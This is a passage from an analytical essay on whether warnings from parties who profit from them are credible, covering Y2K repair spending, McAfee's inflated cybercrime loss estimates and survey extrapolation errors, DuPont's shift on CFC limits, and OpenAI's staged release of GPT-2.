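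He makes a similar argument about small businesses. The United States had over 23 million of them, many unprepared, and few reported trouble. President Clinton's Y2K council explained that companies tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Surveys before the new year had already found that over 70% of companies had experienced some failure, almost always without the public noticing. Quiggin points out that this amounts to admitting that most small firms could wait for a fault and then fix it. But their experience is little evidence about banks, because a shop with an accounting package can write receipts by hand for a day, which a bank with millions of accounts and thirty-year-old software can't do.

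Programmers who worked on large systems have a different kind of evidence, the faults they found. One who replied to Quiggin's later essay *Y2K* had written software for medical laboratories, and said his team found errors that would have affected companies testing millions of patients in Queensland. Such reports establish that the repairs removed real faults, but not how bad the consequences would have been, because nobody left the faulty software running to find out.

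A few businesses left the Year 2000 fault unrepaired because they neglected to install an update. Shops that hadn't installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that skipped an upgrade couldn't access any of its accounts. These cases are the closest thing to a controlled experiment, since other customers had the same software with the repair. They suggest that the unrepaired fault was a serious nuisance to a business but well short of a catastrophe, although there was no similar comparison for a telephone network.

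The scenarios in which modern life stopped depended mostly on embedded chips, and the predictions about these chips are easier to check. In late 1998 and early 1999 the Senate committee heard projections that 2–3% would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs can't account for that difference, because the tests concerned how the chips themselves behaved.

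Quiggin thinks the alarm should have ended sooner. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999 and 65% later. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, he argues, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is a strong argument against predictions of mass failure but a weaker one against predictions of a few serious failures, because if three independent critical failures were expected in a year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. Brown and Campbell also noted that errors before the new year tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which a business can often do without for a while.

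By then, in any case, most of the money had been spent. According to International Data Corporation's yearly figures, which leave out items such as legal fees, the United States had spent $79 billion by the end of 1998, out of an eventual $114 billion. Stopping all work on New Year's Day 1999 would have saved less than a third of the total.

The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary. But it had spent nearly two years urging people to make that effort, so it was hardly neutral, and its report contains no estimate of the cost or risks of a smaller programme. Quiggin, who had his own predictions to defend, found the same gap in Australia, where the government's 17-page report on a national bill of A$12 billion included no cost-benefit analysis. The evidence best supports the view that banks, governments and other owners of large old systems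 needed to repair them, but that forecasts of general breakdown were badly inflated and led many others to pay for checks they didn't need.

### What the lawyers wanted

In his longer study, Quiggin concludes that consultants merely amplified and profited from a fear that already existed, and did little lobbying, though in a 2009 blog post, *An echo of Y2K*, he complained that governments had relied on reports from consultants "with an obvious axe to grind." The study puts more weight on the incentives of managers deciding whether to pay. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown, while one who recommended checking everything was safe either way, since a quiet new year would look like success.

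The threat of lawsuits made this worse. An American jury was unlikely to forgive a company that had known about the fault and chosen to do nothing. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits for compensation, spent so much more than Italy. If so, part of the spending came from fear of the courts and is weak evidence of the danger from computers.

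The risk of lawsuits also affected what companies told one another. Companies risked being sued if they called their systems ready and the systems failed, but they risked losing customers if they admitted to problems. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness. It also eased fears that competitors who shared information would break antitrust law. A second Act, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged the two sides to fix a fault before going to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded listed companies that the rules against fraud covered what they told investors about the problem. The same rules now cover what an AI company writes in its share prospectus.

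Even after the first Act, companies remained guarded. In a survey presented to the Senate committee in July 1999, 22% of firms felt they were in better shape than their lawyers allowed them to say. Brown and Campbell thought such caution could lead a firm's customers to make unnecessary preparations. Lawyers who were only protecting their clients could thus inflate the threat without trying to frighten anyone. Brown and Campbell also thought publicity gave companies a reason to sound more confident than the facts justified. A company's statement about its own readiness was therefore poor evidence either way unless it came with test results.

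### Paying the firm that made the mistake

Most remedy sellers profit from a danger that someone else created, but many software companies had created the Year 2000 problem themselves. By 1999, nearly every major software company had posted advice on repairs, often for its own programs. In testimony to Congress, the Information Technology Association of America, the industry's trade body, warned of "tremendous negative consequences" for economies and governments worldwide. It added that its members were helping customers with new products and with repairs to old ones.

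Some vendors, like CyberCash, gave the repair away. Others charged for a version that could handle the year 2000, so customers who had bought the faulty program had to pay again for one that worked. These vendors were both giving a producer warning and selling the remedy. Admitting the fault was to some extent a statement against interest, because it could bring lawsuits and damage the firm's reputation. But it also gave every owner of the old program a reason to buy the new one, and customers whose records were all in one company's format couldn't easily switch to another. The 1998 Act further reduced the risk of admitting a fault. That was good for public safety, but it made a vendor's admission weaker evidence that the danger was large.

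Customers could check the warning about their own systems by setting a computer's clock forward, as de Jager had done, but they couldn't test the claim that the world's economy would suffer if they didn't pay for repairs.

The makers profited from the alarm, but it also hurt some of their sales. In the autumn of 1999, IBM reported slower sales of its more complex systems, because customers who had finished their repairs didn't want to install anything new until January.

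## Computer-security firms and their estimates of cybercrime losses

Unlike the Year 2000 forecasts, estimates of what computer crime costs can't be checked on a known date. Many victims keep quiet, and some never notice the theft. In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee said that data theft and cybercrime had cost the world's businesses more than $1 trillion in the previous year. The crime was real, but McAfee got the figure by multiplying up from a survey of about 1,000 people, and it didn't explain the calculation for three years.

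A security firm is a remedy seller, because other people commit the crimes and it sells protection. The value of that protection to a customer depends on how much the customer expects to lose. Suppose a company thinks hackers will cost it $1 million a year, and a product would prevent half the damage. The product is then worth up to $500,000 a year. If a report persuades the company that it will lose $3 million a year, the same product is worth up to $1.5 million. Most companies have little idea how much they will lose, so a published figure can influence them a good deal.

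### How McAfee reached a trillion dollars

Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced the number for the news organisation ProPublica. In 2008 McAfee commissioned a report on data theft during the economic downturn and put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge. A marketing company surveyed technology executives around the world. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report, which found that the companies had lost an average of $4.6 million each in intellectual property, or $4.6 billion in total.

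The report gave no worldwide total. Viveros said people kept asking for one, so McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. To reach a trillion dollars, they must have assumed roughly 200,000 such companies, all losing about as much as the ones in the survey. McAfee put the trillion-dollar figure in the headline of its press release.

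Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the release a few days earlier and raised concerns. She is almost certain she called the number unsupportable, but Viveros said Purdue never told McAfee that. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor whom McAfee had listed as a contributor, learned of the figure only after the announcement and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal". Within days, a security consultant pointed out that the American economy produced about $14 trillion a year.

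President Obama nevertheless used the figure in his first major speech on cybersecurity, in May 2009. The policy review he was presenting cited McAfee's press release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, said she had been comfortable with the number because it seemed to come from Purdue, though the researchers there didn't believe it.

General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, was still quoting the trillion-dollar estimate in July 2012, when he urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. Friedman observed that arms makers leave it to officers to talk about the danger, and Alexander was doing so here with a figure from a security vendor.

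Alexander also credited Symantec, McAfee's main competitor, with an estimate that theft of intellectual property cost American companies $250 billion a year. Symantec had only repeated the figure, and its footnote cited the wrong paper. The right paper led to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it hadn't developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document that credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI. Senator Susan Collins then attributed the figure to Alexander in the Senate.

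### Why one answer can add $10 billion

McAfee was not alone in scaling up survey results to estimate total losses. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed why this gives such unreliable totals. They worked for Microsoft, whose software criminals attack, so they may have had some reason to prefer low estimates, but anyone can check their arithmetic.

To turn a survey into a national total, a researcher scales up each answer:

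**Amount added to the total = reported loss × (population ÷ number of respondents)**

In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each reported loss is multiplied by 200,000 to estimate the national total. One person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to that estimate, and usually nobody checks whether the person lost the money. McAfee's multiplier was only around 200, but companies report bigger losses. A single company that overstated its loss by $50 million would have added about $10 billion.

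Errors in survey answers don't cancel out, because a loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. Suppose each respondent represents 200,000 people, and one respondent lost $500. If she forgets the loss and answers zero, the estimate falls by $100 million. If someone records her answer as $50,000, the estimate rises by $9.9 billion, and 99 other respondents who each lost $500 would have to forget their losses to offset the error.

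People may also overstate their losses because they are angry or because they count a dispute with an online shop that wasn't a crime. Some surveys asked how much the thief gained, which a victim can hardly know. Companies make similar mistakes. Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, a lecture on two decades of online crime, noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put its losses from an attack at $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million.

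The problem gets worse when victims are rare. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on 20 people. If their losses are as unequal as American household wealth, about half the total will come from one of them. If only 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, as many as half of the reported losses could be fictitious.

In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft. It threw out two answers that looked wrong and estimated losses at $15.6 billion. Keeping those answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate.

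Surveys can also underestimate losses. Most small samples will miss the few victims with enormous losses, and a researcher who discards every huge answer will discard some true ones. The Commission's estimates went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, although it didn't sell software, so an extreme figure doesn't prove that anyone wanted one. But a vendor has good reason to recheck a surprisingly low total and less reason to recheck a very high one, which can attract publicity, so published estimates could be too high even if nobody lied.

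### The lower estimate

McAfee later hired the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to build a better model, and the resulting estimate undercut McAfee's own. CSIS (2013) first put the worldwide cost between $100 billion and $500 billion. McAfee's chief technology officer said that nobody had put any rigour behind the earlier estimates, which presumably included McAfee's. CSIS's *Net Losses* (2014) then put the cost between $375 billion and $575 billion.

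For the 2014 figure, CSIS collected data on 51 countries and scaled them up to the world in three ways, none of which it found satisfactory. The national figures ranged from 0.01% of national income in Kenya and 0.02% in Japan to 1.6% in Germany. CSIS thought the countries with low figures were mostly counting badly, because they seemed unlikely to have lost so much less than their neighbours with no better defences. That may well be partly true, but German figures could also have been too high, and CSIS examined that possibility much less closely. This is an example of Kaufmann's double standard, which doesn't require bad faith.

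CSIS also counted extra spending on security as part of the cost of cybercrime, and reasoned that the security market would be shrinking if the problem were getting smaller. Under this approach, a successful sales campaign raises the estimate, which vendors can then use to sell more.

McAfee kept sponsoring these reports, and the estimates went back up. Lewis, in *Economic Impact of Cybercrime*, put the annual loss at close to $600 billion in 2018, and in 2020 Lewis, Shank and Lostri, in *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, put it at nearly $1 trillion. Some in the industry still thought McAfee's figures were too low. Morgan (2020), in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, insisted that the original $1 trillion estimate had been "on the money". But losses could have grown to $1 trillion by 2020 without having been anywhere near that in 2008.

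### Counting losses and defences separately

In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms maker BAE, estimated in a report for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, or 1.8% of national income. Many experts didn't believe the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics what the evidence supported. They published their findings in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012). Ross Anderson, the first author, had already harshly criticized McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate.

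The group sorted crimes by how much they depended on computers and separated victims' losses from spending on defence. Most of the same researchers repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern.

| Type of crime | Example | Loss per person per year | Spending on defence (2012 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional crime that has moved online | Tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds of dollars | Much less than the loss |
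| Older crime that computers have transformed | Payment card fraud | Tens of dollars | About equal to the loss |
| New computer crime | Fake antivirus software | Tens of cents | With indirect costs, at least ten times what criminals earn |

The criminals behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent over $1 billion blocking spam. Anderson and colleagues also estimated that people spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software, compared with about $400 million for police work on cybercrime. They recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals.

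The comparison doesn't prove that the defences were a waste. Losses might be low because people bought protection, just as the town in Arthur's fable hired rat preventers and saw no rats. The right test would compare the money spent with the losses it prevented, which nobody had measured.

The researchers also left industrial espionage and extortion out of their figures because they found no reliable evidence of how large these losses were. Anderson remembered that, some 25 years earlier, security salesmen had told a bank where he worked that it was secretly paying extortionists, and had refused to accept its truthful denials. But stolen business secrets made up most of Detica's total and were the subject of McAfee's survey. The study gave good reason to reject both totals, but it did not show that the true losses from espionage were small.

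One of the low figures soon looked badly out of date. The 2019 study put losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, at "well over $10 million". Woods (2023) points out in *Research Redux* that the 2019 study's data ended in 2017, just before an epidemic that led to insurance claims in the billions. Researchers with nothing to sell can also underestimate a danger, particularly one that is growing fast.

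### What official figures now show

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, or about $60 per American, in just over a million complaints to the FBI, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The FBI adds up complaints instead of extrapolating from a sample, so one false answer can't add billions to the total, but the total leaves out everyone who doesn't complain. Fraud made up almost 85% of the losses, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and cryptocurrency scams were the largest part. Antivirus software does little to protect people who are persuaded to send the money themselves.

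KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025) provides the best recent figure for Britain, estimating that businesses lose £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of national income. The government published it while introducing a cyber security bill. A companion study in *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) put theft of intellectual property at between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. Detica had claimed £9.6 billion for intellectual property theft alone in 2011, when the economy was smaller.

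KPMG's total covers successful attacks that cost at least £500, with an average cost of about £195,000, according to techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*. A few huge losses probably account for much of the total. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* reports that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 cost an estimated £1.9 billion, about an eighth of KPMG's figure for a whole year. A survey's estimate would be much too low if it missed such a company, and far too high if it included the company and extrapolated from its loss.

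British security firms took in £13.2 billion, according to *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2025* (2025). That is nearly as much as KPMG's estimate of cybercrime losses, though some of the revenue may come from customers abroad.

### Real attacks and the wrong total

Vendors can fairly reply that companies hide their losses. When hackers broke into Google in 2010, they also stole from 34 other large companies, and CSIS found that only one of those had publicly admitted it. In Australia, only 44% of the companies that had suffered attacks reported them. If unreported attacks cost as much on average as reported ones, the true total would be a little over twice the reported total. It could be higher if companies are more likely to hide their worst losses, but that possibility doesn't support any particular figure, such as a trillion dollars.

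Security firms also see attacks that others don't, because their software runs on their customers' machines. Anderson and colleagues themselves used such data, from Microsoft's malware removal tool, to estimate how many British computers criminals had taken over. But a firm that detects a break-in learns how the attacker got in, but usually not what the stolen files were worth. Mulliner was similarly reliable about Krupp's orders for machinery but not about how fast Krupp would turn out guns.

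McAfee exaggerated the size of a real threat. Someone who rightly rejected its trillion-dollar estimate but concluded that the danger was made up would have been unprepared for ransomware. Losses may also grow now that AI models can find software flaws, but that wouldn't make the 2009 figure a better estimate of losses in 2008.

A company can decide whether to back up its files knowing only that the threat exists, but a government needs a rough estimate of the threat's size to decide how much to spend and on what. A wrong estimate can even help the criminals. Anderson and colleagues found that inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers had convinced some police forces that the problem was too big to tackle, although a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents.

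## DuPont and the limits on its own refrigerant gases

In September 1986 the American chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), asked governments to limit worldwide emissions of the gases. CFCs cooled most of the world's refrigerators, but they also damaged the ozone layer. Eighteen months later DuPont promised to stop making them. Unlike the arms makers and antivirus companies, DuPont was supporting limits on its own product. It also hoped to profit from those limits by selling the replacements, and historians still disagree about how much that hope influenced the company.

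CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn or poison people, and they react with hardly anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Their stability also lets them drift up intact to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone (oxygen with three atoms in each molecule) absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light breaks the CFCs apart and frees their chlorine. Lubkin, in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, set out the next two steps in 1975:

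**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can destroy another ozone molecule. Chemists at the time believed that one chlorine atom could destroy about a thousand ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. CFCs also rise so slowly that the ozone layer would keep thinning for ten years or more after the last CFC factory closed.

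### From a promise to a phase-out

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. DuPont responded the following June with an almost full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. If reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, the company wrote, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." It added that no experiment had yet shown any depletion and that getting definitive information would take three years. About two weeks later, the company's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish," according to a trade magazine quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account.

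The promise did not require DuPont to do anything until somebody decided what counted as reputable evidence. Meanwhile the company opposed regulation, and a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, other brands followed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978. Most European governments did not ban them, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market.

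In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs to refrigeration and other uses. DuPont helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose this. The lobby was hardly needed, because the new Reagan administration disliked regulation and scientists were lowering their estimates of the damage. Those falling estimates made DuPont's doubts more reasonable then than they look now. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone. A 1981 industry assessment kept by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that new chemical data had cut the calculated loss from about 10% to about 6% within a year. By 1983 the Academy expected a loss of only 2 to 4%.

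In 1985 British scientists announced that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted. World CFC production was growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effects of further growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They advised holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

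In September, DuPont said publicly that it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions. But it added that scientists couldn't yet specify a safe rate of growth, so it would be "prudent" to limit emissions through an international agreement. EPA officials were meanwhile saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating.

A year later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production over roughly a decade, which was more than DuPont had ever asked for. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused to stop production, saying the evidence didn't show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out.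 According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988), its CFC sales were worth $600 million a year. Three senators had recently written to remind the company of its old promise, though DuPont said their letter made no difference.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize DuPont's financial incentives. By the 1980s DuPont made little profit on its two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12. American producers had idle capacity after losing the spray-can market, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs hadn't risen for more than ten years. Forecasters expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. The replacements would also be harder to make, which would keep smaller competitors out. Customers would probably accept the higher price because the gas is only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

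A rough calculation shows why this was attractive. DuPont later hoped that one family of substitutes, HCFCs, could meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. Selling 40% of the old volume at five times the old price would double its revenue (0.4 × 5 = 2), though its profits might have grown much less, because the new factories would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But hardly anyone would pay five times as much while CFCs were still on sale, so the new business depended on regulation. DuPont was fairly open about this in its 1986 statement, where it complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the "needed incentives" and estimated that with them it could introduce alternatives in about five years.

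In a popular version of this explanation, DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy it. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading replacement, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Protocol.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, called this version of events "simply erroneous" in a reply published by Grist (2011). Chemists could name plausible substitutes as soon as CFCs came under suspicion. But in 1979 DuPont reported that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research, and it soon stopped working on them. In mid-1986 it gave the EPA the same assessment. This time environmentalists and officials presented it more hopefully, so people heard that substitutes were possible rather than impractical.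 In Parson's view, DuPont accepted mild limits because of the scientific evidence, then protested loudly when the negotiators went further. The important technical advances came only from 1988 onwards.

Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 journal article that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description fits an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. But Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 argument doesn't depend on a secret breakthrough. They call DuPont's progress on substitutes limited and report only that European producers suspected a breakthrough. A company can support a rule because it expects to develop substitutes before its rivals do, even if it has none to sell yet.

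In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) used patents to test the secret-breakthrough story. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them once the Protocol was signed, before a competitor did. Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes, by application date. The number was low and flat until 1987, then rose gradually. Relative to patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents on the substitutes increased by about 400%, or by about 135% under a second statistical method. The gradual rise is good evidence against a hidden breakthrough, but weaker evidence about DuPont's motives, because the count covers the whole industry and can't measure what DuPont's managers hoped to earn.

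DuPont's research spending fits the same pattern. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the programme in 1986. It then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Success was far from certain, because a patented process for making a gas still left much work before a factory could produce one safe for use in cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that a promising cleaning solvent had poisoned laboratory animals before its two-year safety test was over, and that HFC-134a still had to pass its own tests.

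The likelihood of regulation helps explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide by 1986 whether to restrict American production. Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Rules that applied only in the United States could have let European companies take over the market, as had happened with spray cans. A treaty would bind ICI too, and DuPont supported the Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

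So even a company that cared only about money had reason to resist American rules in 1980 and welcome international ones in 1986. The two explanations are harder to separate than the debate between their supporters suggests, because avoiding a loss to European competitors is also a financial motive. Fear of lawsuits could have been another, since a company that kept selling CFCs after its own scientist had served on the Ozone Trends Panel would have been harder to defend in court. But neither Parson's reply nor Maxwell and Briscoe's article contains evidence that this fear influenced the decision.

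DuPont's March 1988 decision is the best evidence that the science mattered. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and that one vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the credit. But the substitutes' commercial prospects can't have improved much in the nine days between the panel's report and the announcement, so the panel's findings must explain the timing. They either convinced the managers or made stricter rules almost certain. The hope of profit better explains why DuPont didn't fight as hard as it had in 1980.

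### What the limits earned

The limits were less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make on CFCs as supplies became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the big producers benefited substantially from the treaty, but they give expected prices and no profit figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

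DuPont opposed the restrictions on HCFCs and told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace them. It also resisted a faster end to CFCs. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects dire industry predictions, quotes DuPont's January 1990 testimony that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption." In October 1991, after new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, the company adopted 1996 as its own target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

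By then DuPont was investing heavily in substitutes, and its executives had urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that the company, which had once emphasised scientific uncertainty, now emphasised the risks of delay. Its position had changed along with its business, but the new evidence supported the new position.

### An interested company and a real danger

The evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone didn't depend on DuPont's word. In September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. C&EN (1988) reported that ClO rose to about 500 times its normal concentration while ozone fell sharply. Scientists also measured the ozone loss before the treaty's cuts took effect, whereas defenders of the Year 2000 repairs had to infer the danger from a disaster that didn't happen.

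The case is therefore a counterexample to the argument that a warning must be false because the speaker will profit from it. DuPont had a profit motive, but its 1986 statement didn't exaggerate the threat. If anything, it understated the danger, since the company saw no immediate hazard a year after scientists had reported the ozone hole. One case can't show how often warnings from people who stand to profit are true.

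DuPont's interests had affected its reassurances too. In 1975, when it was still making good money from CFCs, it had reason to find the evidence inadequate. Someone who discounted everything the company said in its own interest would have been right to distrust its reassurances in the 1970s. They would also have missed little by ignoring its support for a phase-out in 1988, because the Ozone Trends Panel had already published the evidence. DuPont was a better source on whether the world could manage without CFCs, because it knew more about making refrigerants than about the stratosphere. The head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, called the phase-out announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available.

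DuPont differs from a company that raises an alarm itself, because university chemists identified the danger and the federal government paid for most of the early research. The government spent $14.2 million on the question in the 1975 financial year, while the 19 companies that made the gases had committed at most $1.2 million by the end of 1975. DuPont endorsed limits twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper, when the public was already worried and regulation was likely. DuPont couldn't have created the market for substitutes just by announcing that CFCs were dangerous, because its hopes of profit depended on regulators who already had other reasons to act.

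DuPont could also give up CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business by selling substitutes, whereas AI developers who ask for regulation generally want to go on selling the kind of product they warn about. Friedman sees an obstacle to rules whose costs fall on a few companies, but substitutes weakened it because the largest producers could expect to recover their losses from millions of people who would pay slightly more for a refrigerator.

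## OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 and whether danger attracts customers

DuPont hoped to profit by replacing its dangerous product with a safer one. AI companies face the stranger accusation that calling a product dangerous helps them sell it. This accusation dates back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and its chief executive now calls the worry misplaced. Danger may well attract some buyers to some products, but experiments on warnings give the idea only modest support.

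### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company trained it on 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), over ten times as many as its predecessor. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), remembered searching a dialogue program's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The model was still erratic, producing reasonable text in about half of its attempts on popular subjects and sometimes describing fires burning under water.

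OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. So it published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In an announcement co-written by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but thought a delay would give people time to discuss what such models might do.

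Press coverage, not OpenAI's announcement, called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, recalled that coverage. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against publication because fake media had never been so easy to make. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, left open whether withholding the model was correct but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

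OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text produced by three of these versions.

| Release | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

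The last doubling in size added only 0.19 to the score, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The small gain also means a model nearly as convincing had been public since August.

Outsiders were catching up despite the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, then rebuilt the full-size model with about $50,000 of computing and published it before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that if they could do it, so could an overwhelming number of other people, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023),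 people were still downloading the students' version of the training data nearly 500,000 times a month.

Some specialists did take the worry seriously. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged releases.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that extremists could have used it to produce propaganda for each cause. But when OpenAI released the full model, it had found only some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat.

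In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had nevertheless taught OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each one. OpenAI makes its money by releasing models, so he has an interest in that lesson. But he is probably right about GPT-2. Anyone could download the full model after November 2019, so OpenAI's caution can't explain why no disaster followed, in the way that Y2K repairs might explain why computers had few problems at the start of 2000.

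This was a mild example of threat inflation, as defined for the earlier cases. OpenAI was right that people could misuse GPT-2 but made the danger seem nearer than it was. It also said in November that misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable, and GPT-2's harmless record doesn't count against that prediction.

### Danger as a boast

By March 2019, some people had already accused OpenAI of generating hype. The company did get attention, and its GPT-2 announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so the episode can't show that danger increases sales.

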